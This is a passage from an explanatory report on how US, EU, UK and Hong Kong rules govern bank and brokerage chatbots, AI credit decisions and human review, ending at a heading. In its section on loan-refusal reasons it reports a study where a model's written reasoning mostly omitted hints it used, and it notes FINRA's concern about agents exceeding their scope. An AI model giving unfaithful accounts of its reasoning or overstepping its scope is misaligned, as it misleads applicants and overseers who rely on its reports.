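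The current rule requires approval of "each retail communication". Where a chatbot's reply counts as one, approving the system instead of its messages would not satisfy the rule. It would be quicker, since a principal could examine the chatbot's instructions, its source documents and a few hundred test answers before launch.

Replies that need no advance approval still need supervision, and FINRA's guidance on that is less specific. In Regulatory Notice 24-09, *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), FINRA reminded firms of their existing obligations and said the notice created no new requirements. FINRA also said its rules apply equally to tools a firm builds and tools it buys, including AI features in a vendor's existing product. A firm should evaluate a tool before deploying it.

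FINRA's annual oversight reports give more practical detail, though they offer suggestions rather than rules. The generative AI chapter of the 2026 edition, FINRA's *GenAI*, found that firms were focusing on internal efficiency and most commonly used the technology to summarize documents and extract information from them. It suggests that firms monitor prompts and responses, store logs, track which version of a model was in use, and have people review outputs, with regular checks for errors and bias. Firms could do these checks by reading a sample of outputs after they are sent.

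FINRA published the 2027 edition of its oversight report in December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of member firms had told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA singled out agents that complete tasks with little or no human validation, because they can exceed their intended scope and compound hallucinated errors. Its suggested safeguards include narrow access to systems, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. A chatbot under those limits could still give bad information about a trade, although it could not place one.

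### The proposal to end mandatory approval

FINRA's Regulatory Notice 26-14, published on July 9, 2026, proposes removing the requirement that a principal approve each retail communication (*Regulatory Notice 26-14 Attachment A*, 2026). Each firm would instead write procedures "appropriate to its business, size, structure, and customers" for a principal to review these communications. The procedures would have to be "reasonably designed" to ensure that the communications meet the content standards. The firm would decide which kinds of message a principal must review before use and which a principal can review later.

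To make that decision, a firm would assess risk using a list of factors that FINRA describes as non-exhaustive:

1. how complex the product is, and how familiar the firm or its representative is with it;
2. the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the message, including anyone who was paid for it or endorsed it;
3. whether the message makes a recommendation or promotes a product or service;
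4. whether the product comes from an affiliate or another third party;
5. whether the message appears tailored to a particular audience or person;
6. whether it contains performance data, rankings or comparisons;
7. the medium and method of distribution;
8. any past problems with the firm's or its representatives' communications about such products or through such methods.

A chatbot's reply that an order has gone through would raise few of these concerns, while a reply comparing an affiliate's complex fund with its rivals would raise at least four. Most messages fall between the two, and because the list has no weights or thresholds, two careful firms could treat the same message differently. The fifth factor is especially unclear for chatbots because the text does not specify whether tailoring a reply raises or lowers the risk. A tailored reply may be more useful to the customer, but it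 also sounds more like personal advice.

The second factor makes sense only if a person prepared the message. For AI-generated messages, FINRA suggests firms may consider the qualifications of the people who supervise, validate or review the tool. This is a sensible substitute, but those people may know a lot about software testing and little about bonds, or the reverse.

A firm that stopped reviewing everything in advance would have to train its staff in the procedures and document the training. It would also have to monitor whether staff complied, follow up, and keep evidence of all this to show FINRA on request. A principal would still have to review research reports for retail investors before use and approve anything before the firm filed it with FINRA. Firms could keep approving every retail communication in advance if they found that cheaper or more suitable.

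### FINRA's reasons

The notice's first argument about AI is that messages are hard to classify. The supervisory standard depends on how widely a message is sent and whether it recommends or promotes something, and a firm may not know either when the model writes it. The speed and volume of AI output make the problem worse. Some commenters also told FINRA that requiring a principal's approval conflicts with the extensive use of AI to review communications. FINRA accepts that AI tools can be part of a reasonable supervisory system if the firm vets, tests and monitors them.

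The other main reason was social media. FINRA requires approval for static content, which stays up for a long time, but not for interactive content, which resembles a conversation. But a single post can be both, with text that only its writer can change and comments that other people add in real time. FINRA now thinks the distinction is hard to apply and a poor measure of risk, since an unqualified influencer can mislead people in either format.

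In the notice, FINRA also asks firms what makes it hard to supervise and record mainly factual messages that software writes without human involvement, such as account balances, order updates and price alerts. A chatbot that reports a balance sends much the same information, so the firms' answers may matter for chatbots too.

The proposal would also shorten the rules on recommendations. At present, a retail communication that recommends a security must have a reasonable basis and disclose certain conflicts of interest, such as a financial interest held by the person who prepared it. FINRA would delete these provisions and rely on the general standards of fairness, but would add a ban on presenting past recommendations in an unfair or unbalanced way. Regulation Best Interest would continue to apply to recommendations to retail customers. A firm testing a chatbot would have fewer specific items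 to check, but its reviewers would still have the harder task of judging whether the whole message is balanced.

### What FINRA's filing data show

The communications that firms must file with FINRA give some evidence of how well approval works. A principal must approve each one before the firm files it, so all of them should already have passed a human check. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA's staff reviewed 172,898 retail communications filed after first use and judged 10 percent of them noncompliant. Of another 4,501 filed before first use, they judged 24 percent noncompliant.

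These figures do not give principals' overall error rate, because firms file only certain kinds of communication and "noncompliant" includes technical faults as well as misleading claims. The figures also leave out the drafts that principals stopped or corrected, which are the best measure of what investors might lose if firms approved fewer messages in advance.

New firms must file widely distributed communications in advance during their first year. Of their 1,295 filings, 889 (69 percent) were noncompliant, a much higher share than at other firms. FINRA proposes to start the one-year period at a firm's first filing, because many new firms file nothing for months and so miss part of the advance review.

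The evidence for relaxing another filing rule is weaker. Firms must currently file in advance when they advertise a fund using performance rankings they created themselves. FINRA would let them publish first and file within ten business days. It calls the 13 percent noncompliance rate for these filings relatively low compared with 24 percent for all advance filings. But new firms account for most of that 24 percent. Without them, roughly 190 of 3,206 advance filings were noncompliant, or about 6 percent, so 13 percent is high by comparison. FINRA's reviews of material filed after use took an average of 15 business days in 2025, so a misleading ranking could circulate for about five weeks before the firm learned of the problem. FINRA acknowledges that investors might act on false information before then, but considers the risk low.

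### The comments and the proposal's status

Several people who work in or near supervision support the proposal. Mannello, who has reviewed communications under the current framework, favors a more risk-based one (*Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*). Gupta (2026), in *Regulatory Notice 26-14, Proposed Changes to Modernize Rule 2210*, argues that firms should supervise the model instead of each message. The International Council for Derivative Trading (ICFDT) also supports ending mandatory approval. Its comment focuses on the qualifications factor and discloses that the ICFDT issues credentials and would benefit from a rule that gave them weight.

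Arroyave strongly backs risk-based supervision but finds "insufficient guidance on how to govern the technologies doing the work". Arroyave also points out that a firm must capture a communication before anyone can review it. If a firm switched to sampling its chatbot's replies but failed to store some of them, it would be sampling from an incomplete set.

A year before FINRA published this text, NASAA (2025), the association of state and provincial securities regulators, wrote in response to a broader review that changes should be "narrow and targeted" and put investor protection first. Replacing compulsory approval for most retail communications is a broad change by that standard.

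The main weakness of the proposal is that firms decide how much to review and save money by reviewing less. FINRA acknowledges that oversight of some communications may fall, but expects no material loss of protection because firms remain fully responsible for content. That responsibility deters mistakes more when somebody is likely to notice them. An investor who buys an unsuitable fund after a chat may blame the market, and perhaps only the firm's surveillance would identify the reply as the cause. On the other hand, requiring approval of every promotional message encourages firms to spend as much of a principal's time on a harmless newsletter as on an advertisement for a leveraged product.

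Comments closed on September 11, 2026, but the change is still a proposal. The current approval rule applies until FINRA files a final text with the SEC and the SEC approves it. This can take a long time. Almazora traces the performance-projections change back to February 2017 and notes that the SEC halted an earlier version in 2024, days after its staff had approved it.

### Hong Kong's call for a human reviewer

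Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) issued a circular on generative AI language models on November 12, 2024. It applies to licensed firms that use such models in their regulated business, whether they build the model or buy it. The SFC treats investment recommendations, investment advice and investment research for clients as high-risk uses. For these uses, it expects a person to review the model's output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user. It also expects firms to validate the model, test how its answers change when people rephrase their questions, and tell users they are dealing with AI.

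FINRA's test depends largely on the size of the audience, and the SFC's largely on what the customer might do with the answer, so the two would require human checks on different messages. Suppose a chatbot writes to one customer, "Given your age, move 20 percent of your savings into this bond fund." At a US brokerage this looks like correspondence, so Rule 2210 does not require anyone to approve it in advance, although Regulation Best Interest governs the recommendation. In Hong Kong the same message is investment advice, and a person should check its facts before the customer sees it. A general advertisement for the brokerage's mobile app, sent to 200,000 people, would need a principal's approval in the United States, but it would not fall into the SFC's high-risk category if it gave no advice, recommendation or research.

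The SFC's approach seems better suited to language models, which can give individual advice to thousands of people without sending the same message twice. But a firm that follows the circular can hardly let a chatbot give investment advice live, though it can use a model to draft advice that a human adviser checks and passes on. The review the SFC describes is also limited to facts. Whether the advice suits the client falls under the firm's ordinary duty to make suitable recommendations.

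The circular is guidance, not law, but the SFC can consider a firm's compliance when judging whether the firm is fit to hold a license. A Hong Kong brokerage therefore has a strong reason to employ the reviewer, even though no statute explicitly requires one.

Banks in Hong Kong have separate guidance from their supervisor, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA). In a circular of August 19, 2024, the HKMA extended its 2019 consumer-protection principles for big data and AI to generative AI. The principles cover governance, fairness, disclosure and data privacy. On governance, the HKMA expects banks to keep a human in the loop during the early stage of a customer-facing application, so that people retain control of decisions and the output is accurate and not misleading.

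This is looser than the SFC's request. A bank could meet it by having employees approve every reply for the first few months, or by having call-center staff use the chatbot as an assistant before customers use it directly. The circular sets no fixed length for the early stage, so a bank has to judge when its chatbot has performed well enough to answer customers alone. The bank would be wise to record its evidence, such as the share of replies that staff had to correct in each month of the trial.

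### Financial promotions in Britain

British law uses the word "approve" in a different sense. Under section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a business may not communicate an invitation or inducement to engage in investment activity unless it is authorized, an authorized firm has approved the content, or an exemption applies. Under the Act, investment activity includes many loans and mortgages. Breaking the restriction is a criminal offence.

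A bank is an authorized firm, so it can send its own promotions without outside approval, and the law doesn't require a particular employee to sign each one. Many banks choose to have a compliance officer approve campaigns. Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rules require promotions to be clear, fair and not misleading, and the firm must have systems and controls to achieve this. If a bank's chatbot tells a customer that a risky investment is "as safe as cash", the bank has broken FCA rules even if a compliance officer approved every instruction the chatbot follows.

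Approval is compulsory when the business behind the promotion is not authorized. If an unauthorized start-up wants to advertise an investment on its website, an authorized firm must first check that the page complies with the promotion rules and approve it. Since February 2024, the approving firm has generally needed specific permission from the FCA to do this for others. But the FCA's conduct rules forbid firms to approve investment promotions made during a personal visit, a telephone call or "other interactive dialogue". A conversation with a language-model chatbot on the start-up's website looks like interactive dialogue, though the phrase is older than these chatbots. If it is, no firm could approve the chatbot in advance, and the start-up would need its own authorization or an exemption before the chatbot could promote the investment.

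The Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules in force since July 2023, more broadly requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must give customers information they are likely to understand and can use to make timely decisions. Where appropriate, a firm must test communications before using them and monitor their effect afterward. When dealing with a customer one to one, it should, where appropriate, adapt the information to the customer and ask whether they have understood it.

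For a chatbot, this suggests testing its explanations with customers. A bank could show 200 customers the chatbot's explanation of an overdraft charge and ask them what they would owe if they stayed overdrawn for another week. If a third got it wrong, the explanation would need work, even if a lawyer had found it accurate. The Duty therefore requires more than a correct statement, but a person does not have to read each reply before the customer sees it.

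### Advertised credit terms in the United States

US rules on advertising loans, cards and deposit accounts concern the content of the offer. Regulation Z, the binding rule under the Truth in Lending Act, allows a lender to advertise specific terms only if it offers or will offer them. Some terms trigger further disclosures. For example, a car-loan advertisement that gives the monthly payment must also give the down payment, the repayment terms and the annual percentage rate. A credit-card advertisement with a low introductory rate must label the rate as introductory and state when it ends and what rate follows.

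In the balance-transfer email that a marketing employee asked a chatbot to draft, a reviewer would look for the word "introductory" beside the rate, the end date and the later rate. A simple program could look for them too, and Regulation Z does not require a person to do it. The bank meets these disclosure requirements if the emails it sends are complete and correct, even if no person read them, but a manager's approval does not excuse leaving out the later rate.

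Regulation DD sets similar rules for deposits. An advertisement that gives a rate of return must express it as an "annual percentage yield" and state any minimum balance needed to earn it. A bank could not lawfully advertise the rate alone for the savings account that pays 2.5 percent only on balances over $5,000.

A chatbot's individual replies may fall outside the advertising rules. Regulation Z defines an advertisement as a commercial message in any medium that promotes credit, but its official commentary excludes direct personal contacts, such as a cost estimate for one consumer or the negotiation of a particular loan. The greeting "Ask me about our 0 percent card" is clearly an advertisement. If a customer then asks what it would cost to transfer a $3,200 balance, the answer resembles a personal estimate. But the commentary was written with human employees in mind, and it is uncertain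 whether a machine can have a "personal contact" with thousands of customers at once.

The ban on deceptive practices covers a chatbot's messages whether or not they count as advertisements. For example, a false estimate of a transfer fee can deceive a customer who relies on it. The ban does not require a person to approve messages, and approval is no defense, though good checks may persuade a regulator that a mistake was isolated.

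Lenders that choose recipients from credit-bureau lists have a further duty under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. They must make each person on the list a firm offer and honor it if the person still meets the criteria used to select them. If a language model writes a higher credit limit than the lender set into one of these letters, it could create a dispute about what the lender has promised. Fixing the terms in a template and letting the model write only the surrounding text removes most of that risk and lets one person check the terms once for the whole mailing.

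### Approval requirements by type of message

| Type of message | Jurisdiction | Must a person approve it? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brokerage message to more than 25 retail customers in 30 days that recommends or promotes something | US (FINRA, current rule) | Usually yes, a registered principal | Before use or filing, whichever is earlier |
| The same message under Notice 26-14 | US (FINRA, proposal) | Depends on the firm's own procedures | Before use for the kinds the firm selects |
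| Retail research report | US (FINRA, current rule and proposal) | Yes, a principal or qualified supervisory analyst | Before use |
| Brokerage chatbot's reply to 25 or fewer retail customers | US (FINRA) | No, but the firm must supervise it | Under the firm's procedures, often after use |
| Investment advice, recommendation or research from a language model | Hong Kong (SFC guidance) | A person should review the facts | Before it reaches the client |
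| Customer-facing generative AI at a bank | Hong Kong (HKMA guidance) | People should keep control of decisions | In the early stage of deployment |
| Authorized firm's own promotion | UK | No; it must be clear, fair and not misleading | Testing before use where appropriate |
| Unauthorized firm's investment promotion | UK | An authorized firm must approve it, unless an exemption applies | Before use; not possible for interactive dialogue |
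| Advertised loan, card or deposit terms | US | No; the terms must be accurate and complete | No approval stage in the rules |

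## When can a customer insist on a person or an explanation?

In the European Union, people who buy a financial product through a chatbot can sometimes insist on dealing with a person, and people refused a loan by a computer can ask for an explanation and a human review. US federal law gives customers no general right to insist on a person, but it requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, or offer to give them, whether a machine or an employee made the decision.

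### A person in place of the chatbot

The right to deal with a person comes from Directive 2023/2673, an EU law on financial services sold at a distance, such as online or by phone. Where a firm uses online tools, Article 16d gives consumers "a right to request and to obtain human intervention" before they sign a contract (Council of the EU, 2023). After signing, they have this right only "in justified cases". The help must be in the same language as the pre-contract information, and the firm has the burden of proving that it complied.

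The preamble to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023) mentions chatbots and automated investment advice, but the article itself does not mention chatbots. According to the preamble, the help should be free and available during the firm's business hours. Its examples of justified cases after signing are a renewal, major difficulties for the consumer, and a need for further explanation of the terms. Courts use a preamble to interpret a directive, but a preamble creates no duties of its own.

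The person's job under Article 16d is to explain the product. The article does not require them to read the chat, correct the chatbot's mistakes or change the offer, though a customer can show them a doubtful answer and ask whether it is true.

A customer who asks a chatbot about an overdraft charge at eleven at night would gain little from this right, even at a European bank. The directive covers the agreement to open an account but not later operations such as deposits and withdrawals. The customer could argue that the charge is a major difficulty, but the bank would not have to provide a person until it opened in the morning.

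The right also does not cover every product. Article 16d does not apply when another EU law on the same product has its own rules on explanations, and the preamble names the laws on home loans, investments and insurance. *Changes to distance selling for financial service providers*, by the Austrian law firm DORDA, confirms that Austria's version leaves out home loans and investment advice. Ordinary consumer loans have their own rules too. A customer opening a savings account online can therefore insist on a person, while one taking out a mortgage may have a right only to an explanation, which need not come from a person.

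If a chatbot misdescribes a product, the directive's right of withdrawal may be more useful. For many products, consumers can cancel within 14 days without giving a reason. The period starts only once they have received the contract terms and the required information. The right does not cover products whose price moves with financial markets, such as shares.

Member states had to pass national laws by 19 December 2025 and apply them from 19 June 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023). Most missed the December deadline, and on 30 January 2026 the European Commission sent formal notices to 21 of the 27 members, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU unveils latest infringement package* (2026). The list in Cyprus News Agency's *Daily News* includes Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Poland.

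Some countries have since caught up. Ireland now lets consumers ask for a person instead of an AI chatbot when they buy financial products, as Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026) explains. Austria kept its old law until 1 October. France, which was not among the 21, had its order in force on 19 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ordonnance no 2026-2 relating to the remote marketing of financial services*. The delays matter because a directive binds governments, and a consumer generally cannot enforce one against a private bank until it is part of national law.

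### When a score is a decision

Credit decisions also fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in every member state without national legislation. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the GDPR's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

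Article 22 makes exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorizes it, or when the person has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on contract or consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. In practice, the article often allows a bank to refuse a loan by computer if the applicant can take the matter to a person afterward.

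Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened these rights. The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in outline, treated the rest as a trade secret, and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

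The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. Without the Court's reading, applicants could be left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and the bureau would not owe one for a loan it had not refused.

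The SCHUFA case involved two companies, but its reasoning could also apply within one bank. Suppose a chatbot interviews loan applicants and its language model rates each from one to five. If the loan officer refuses nearly everyone rated one or two, the rating looks much like SCHUFA's score. The bank has a better argument that a person decided if the officer receives only a transcript and forms a view from it.

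The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and the Court had to decide what that phrase means.

The Court held that the firm must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A firm that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a court or data-protection authority, which weighs the firm's interest against the person's.

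### The new Consumer Credit Directive

The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 that are not secured on a home. Unlike those in Article 22, its rights apply whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision.

The applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, and can give their view of it. They can also ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant that it used automated processing and how to contest the result.

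The directive's rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026. On 1 October, Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros* (2026) reported that the Commission had given 16 late member states two months to put the directive into national law. Spain still lacked the new protections a few days later, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo* (2026). Where the directive is not yet national law, a refused applicant has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

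### Meaningful human involvement

A lender can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision, but guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities require more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome and must consider all the relevant data. The UK Parliament's human rights committee set out similar conditions in 2026.

Suppose a loan officer handles 200 automated refusals a day, with two minutes for each. The screen shows a score and a "confirm" button, and the officer needs a manager's permission to approve a loan against the score. An officer in this position is rubber-stamping the system's refusals. Their decision would be more convincing if they could open the application, the chat transcript and the bank statements, and approve the loan without asking a manager.

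The share of refusals that officers reverse is useful evidence but easy to misread. An officer who reverses one refusal in 2,000 may be following the score blindly or working with a very accurate system. A note in the officer's own words about what they examined is better evidence, as long as the bank does not let a language model write it.

British law now permits more automated decisions, because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. The act defines a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Firms can generally make such decisions without meeting one of the three exceptions in EU law, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. They must still give the customer information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. For someone refused a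 loan, the difference from EU law is small, because EU lenders can often rely on the contract exception.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates a system according to its intended use. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating people's creditworthiness and setting their credit scores, but not detecting fraud. Answering customers' questions is not on the list, so an ordinary service chatbot that explains fees or finds a form is not high-risk, even though a wrong answer could cost someone money.

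The same chatbot could become high-risk if the bank used it to rate loan applicants. A chatbot that collects an applicant's details and passes them to a separate scoring system is harder to classify. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people. Copying a salary into a form looks procedural, but concluding from a conversation that an applicant has an "unstable income" looks much more like profiling.

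Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, override its output and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A bank using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules don't require a person to approve each credit score. Human-on-the-loop monitoring could therefore be enough under the AI Act, even where the GDPR gives a refused applicant the right to an individual review.

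These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union changed the timetable in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. The new date for the listed high-risk uses is 2 December 2027, according to Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, and the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Cuatrecasas cites the amended Article 113 and confirms that the date covers access to essential services, the category that includes credit scoring. Systems already on the market by then may have a further grace period.

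The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a significant decision, but only where other EU law does not already provide one. Borrowers will probably gain little from this right, because the GDPR and the credit directive already give them most of the same protection.

### Telling customers that they are talking to AI

Another duty in the AI Act, Article 50, does cover ordinary service chatbots. The provider of a system that interacts directly with people must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and AKOS that the Omnibus did not postpone it. A bank that gives its chatbot a human name and an employee's photograph will probably need a clear notice.

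Providers must also put a machine-readable mark on text and other content that their systems generate. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that systems already on the market before August have until 2 December 2026 to comply. The mark helps software identify AI text, but a customer reading a reply would still depend on the notice.

Under Utah's disclosure law, as amended in 2025, a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction generally has to disclose it only when the customer clearly asks whether they are talking to a person or a machine. People in licensed occupations must disclose it at the start of certain high-risk conversations, such as those that collect financial information and give personal advice that someone could rely on for an important decision. A bank using an ordinary chatbot would usually have to disclose that it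 is AI only if the customer asked.

The EU rule protects customers who would not think to ask. Utah's law, however, usefully bars a business from defending itself against a consumer-protection claim by arguing that the AI made the statement. Air Canada tried a similar argument in the Moffatt case and lost.

Disclosure warns customers to be careful, but it does not correct wrong answers. Neither law's disclosure rule gives customers a right to speak to a person.

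### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the US, Regulation B generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses a consumer credit, its adverse action notice must give the main reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to request them.

The reasons must be specific, so a lender cannot merely write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered or scored. It advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

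If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the notice to name the bureau that supplied the report and give any credit score the lender used. The notice must also state the applicant's rights to get a free copy of the report and to dispute errors in it.

A chatbot can trigger these duties before the customer fills in an application form. A customer might write, "I earn $38,000 and missed two card payments last year. Could I get a $10,000 loan?" If the chatbot only describes the bank's general lending criteria, it is providing information. But if it evaluates the customer's details and replies that the bank would not lend to them, the inquiry counts as an application under the commentary. The bank then owes the customer a notice, but it may not realize it has refused anyone if it has not planned for such conversations.

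### Can a language model write the reasons?

A language model can safely word the reasons if another system has already identified them. Under the commentary, a lender that uses a scorecard can choose the main reasons in several ways, such as comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average at or just above the pass mark | Difference |
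|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 62 | 60 | +2 |
| Share of card limits in use | 28 | 45 | −17 |
| Time with current employer | 15 | 40 | −25 |
| Income compared with debts | 50 | 55 | −5 |
| Total | 155 | 200 | −45 |

The two largest shortfalls are time with the employer and use of card limits. A language model can turn them into clear sentences, and a simple program or an employee can check that the letter gives those reasons and no others. If the model changes "time with current employer" to "unstable employment", the check should stop the letter, because a job can be very stable even if someone has held it for only eight months.

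A loan refusal is much harder to explain if the language model made the decision after reading a conversation. If asked why it refused the loan, the model will write a plausible answer, but that answer may not describe what produced the refusal. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into test questions. When the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, but a lender needs evidence about its own system before it relies on such explanations.

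The lender could test a stated reason by changing one fact. If the stated reason is eight months of employment, a tester could change that to six years, leave the rest of the application alone and run the decision 50 times. If refusals fall from 50 to three, employment was probably a main reason. If they fall only to 48, the explanation is doubtful. It is not necessarily false, because heavy card debt might have been enough for a refusal on its own. The tester would then have to change the facts in combination. Four facts with two possible values each give 16 versions of the application, or 800 runs at 50 runs each.

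A lender could do this for a sample of refusals but probably would not do it for every applicant. It is simpler for the language model to collect the facts, the applicant to confirm them, and a scorecard to make the decision, because the lender can trace the scorecard's reasons. If the language model makes the decision alone, the lender should not use the model's explanation in the notice without checking it independently.

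### What the 2026 rewrite kept

The CFPB's 2026 rewrite of Regulation B kept the adverse action notice requirements. It removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could break the rule by disproportionately harming a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programs for disadvantaged groups.

A lender's stated reasons for its decision now matter more to an applicant who suspects discrimination. Under Regulation B, the applicant would need evidence that the lender treated people differently because of race or another protected characteristic; unequal results from the lender's model are no longer enough. A false or shifting reason could help to show that different treatment.

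The CFPB explained in two circulars how the notice rules apply to AI. In 2022 it said that a lender cannot excuse a vague notice by citing its model's complexity. In 2023 it added that a lender must not pick the nearest reason on the CFPB's sample form if that reason is not the true one. For example, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague if a lender had cut someone's credit limit because of particular purchases.

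Neither circular was binding, and the CFPB's mass withdrawal of guidance in May 2025 included circulars, so neither reliably shows how the agency now intends to enforce the rules. But Regulation B still requires specific reasons, and its commentary requires those reasons to be the actual ones, with no exception for complicated models.

### A loan refused after a chatbot interview

Suppose a nurse asks a lender's chatbot for an €8,000 car loan. The nurse has worked at the same hospital for six years but moved to a new ward eight months ago. The language model records eight months with the current employer. A scorecard then gives the nurse the 155 points in the table and refuses the loan within a minute. With six years recorded, the nurse would have earned 58 points for time with the employer instead of 15 and passed with a total of 198.

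In an EU country that has adopted the new credit directive, the nurse should know from the start that the interviewer is AI. The distance-selling directive's right to deal with a person probably does not apply, because consumer credit has its own rules on explanations. After the refusal, the lender must tell the nurse that it used automated processing and explain how to contest the decision.

The nurse can then ask for an explanation. The lender could follow the Court's suggestion in the Dun & Bradstreet case and explain that it counted eight months of employment and that a longer period would have changed the result. This would be more useful than a list of the four factors because the nurse would see the mistake immediately. The nurse could then send an employment contract and use the GDPR right to have inaccurate data corrected.

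A loan officer would have to review the assessment and the decision. Rerunning the scorecard with the same eight months does not count as a review. An officer with the power to approve the loan who reads the contract and corrects the record has reviewed the case properly. The lender may still refuse the loan for another reason, because the right to a review does not entitle the nurse to the loan.

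If an officer had clicked "confirm" before the refusal went out, the lender might argue that a person had made the decision and Article 22 did not apply. The nurse could dispute whether the officer's involvement was meaningful, but would not need to win that argument to get a review, because the credit directive also covers partly automated decisions. In a country that has not yet adopted the directive, the nurse's right to a review could depend on winning it.

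If the same thing happened in the United States with an $8,000 loan, the lender would have to send an adverse action notice giving the reasons or offering to provide them, even if the nurse contested nothing. The notice would probably list "length of employment" and "proportion of card limits in use". It would not have to mention the eight months, so the nurse might assume that the lender considers six years too short.

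The notice probably complies with Regulation B because it accurately names the factors the scorecard used, even though one of the facts behind them was wrong. The right to dispute a credit report is little help, since the error came from the lender's own chatbot, not a bureau. The nurse can ask the lender to look again, and many lenders would, but Regulation B does not require a human review. If the nurse complains to a regulator or sues, the chat transcript will be the best evidence of the mistake. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep the information they used to evaluate a consumer's application until 25 months after they notify the applicant.

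## What limits language models in back-office work?

A bank may use a language model to draft almost any internal document, but the bank, and sometimes a named person, remains responsible for decisions based on that document. A reviewer can correct most errors in a draft. Confidentiality, dependence on outside suppliers and record-keeping also limit how a bank can use these models, and review does much less to address them.

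The OCC, a US bank regulator, also used AI to help prepare its November framework for examiners, and it states in a footnote that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content.

### Credit memos

A credit memo describes a borrower, analyzes its finances and recommends whether to lend. A language model can summarize the accounts, describe the industry and draft the analysis. Under US safety-and-soundness guidelines, a bank should consider the borrower's overall financial condition, its willingness to repay and the value of any collateral before committing to a loan. The guidelines do not specify who must do this. The bank's own credit policy usually does, for example by letting one officer approve loans of up to $1 million and sending larger ones to a committee. Federal law does require a bank's board to approve large loans to the bank's own directors and executives in advance.

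An error in a memo can affect a borrower who never sees it. Suppose a furniture maker applies for a loan that would raise its debt payments to $3 million a year. The bank's policy requires cash flow of at least 1.25 times those payments. The audited accounts in the company's annual report show cash flow of $3.3 million, or 1.1 times the payments, so the application should fail. But the chief executive's letter in the same report gives an "adjusted" figure of $4.2 million, which ignores $900,000 spent on closing a factory. A language model summarizing the report gives the cash flow as $4.2 million and leaves out the word "adjusted".

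The loan officer copies the figure into the memo, and a spreadsheet correctly calculates a ratio of 1.4. A colleague checks that the memo matches the summary, and the bank approves the loan. Even searching the annual report for "4.2" would seem to confirm the figure, because the number does appear there.

The ratio also goes into the loan's risk grade, which helps determine the interest rate and how much the bank sets aside for losses. Those reserves appear in the bank's quarterly report to its regulators, so the error reaches the regulators too. The furniture maker can barely afford its loan, and it won't be able to make the payments if its cash flow falls by more than about 9 percent.

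With another borrower, the model might mistake a half-year figure for a full year's and cause the bank to refuse a sound loan. Regulation B covers business credit too, and a large company can request written reasons for a refusal. The bank would then wrongly tell the company that its cash flow was too low.

Human review can fix this sort of error, but only if the reviewer opens the audited cash-flow statement. A link from each figure to its source page would save time. But here the link would lead to the chief executive's letter, and the reviewer would have to know why that is the wrong page.

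### Investment research

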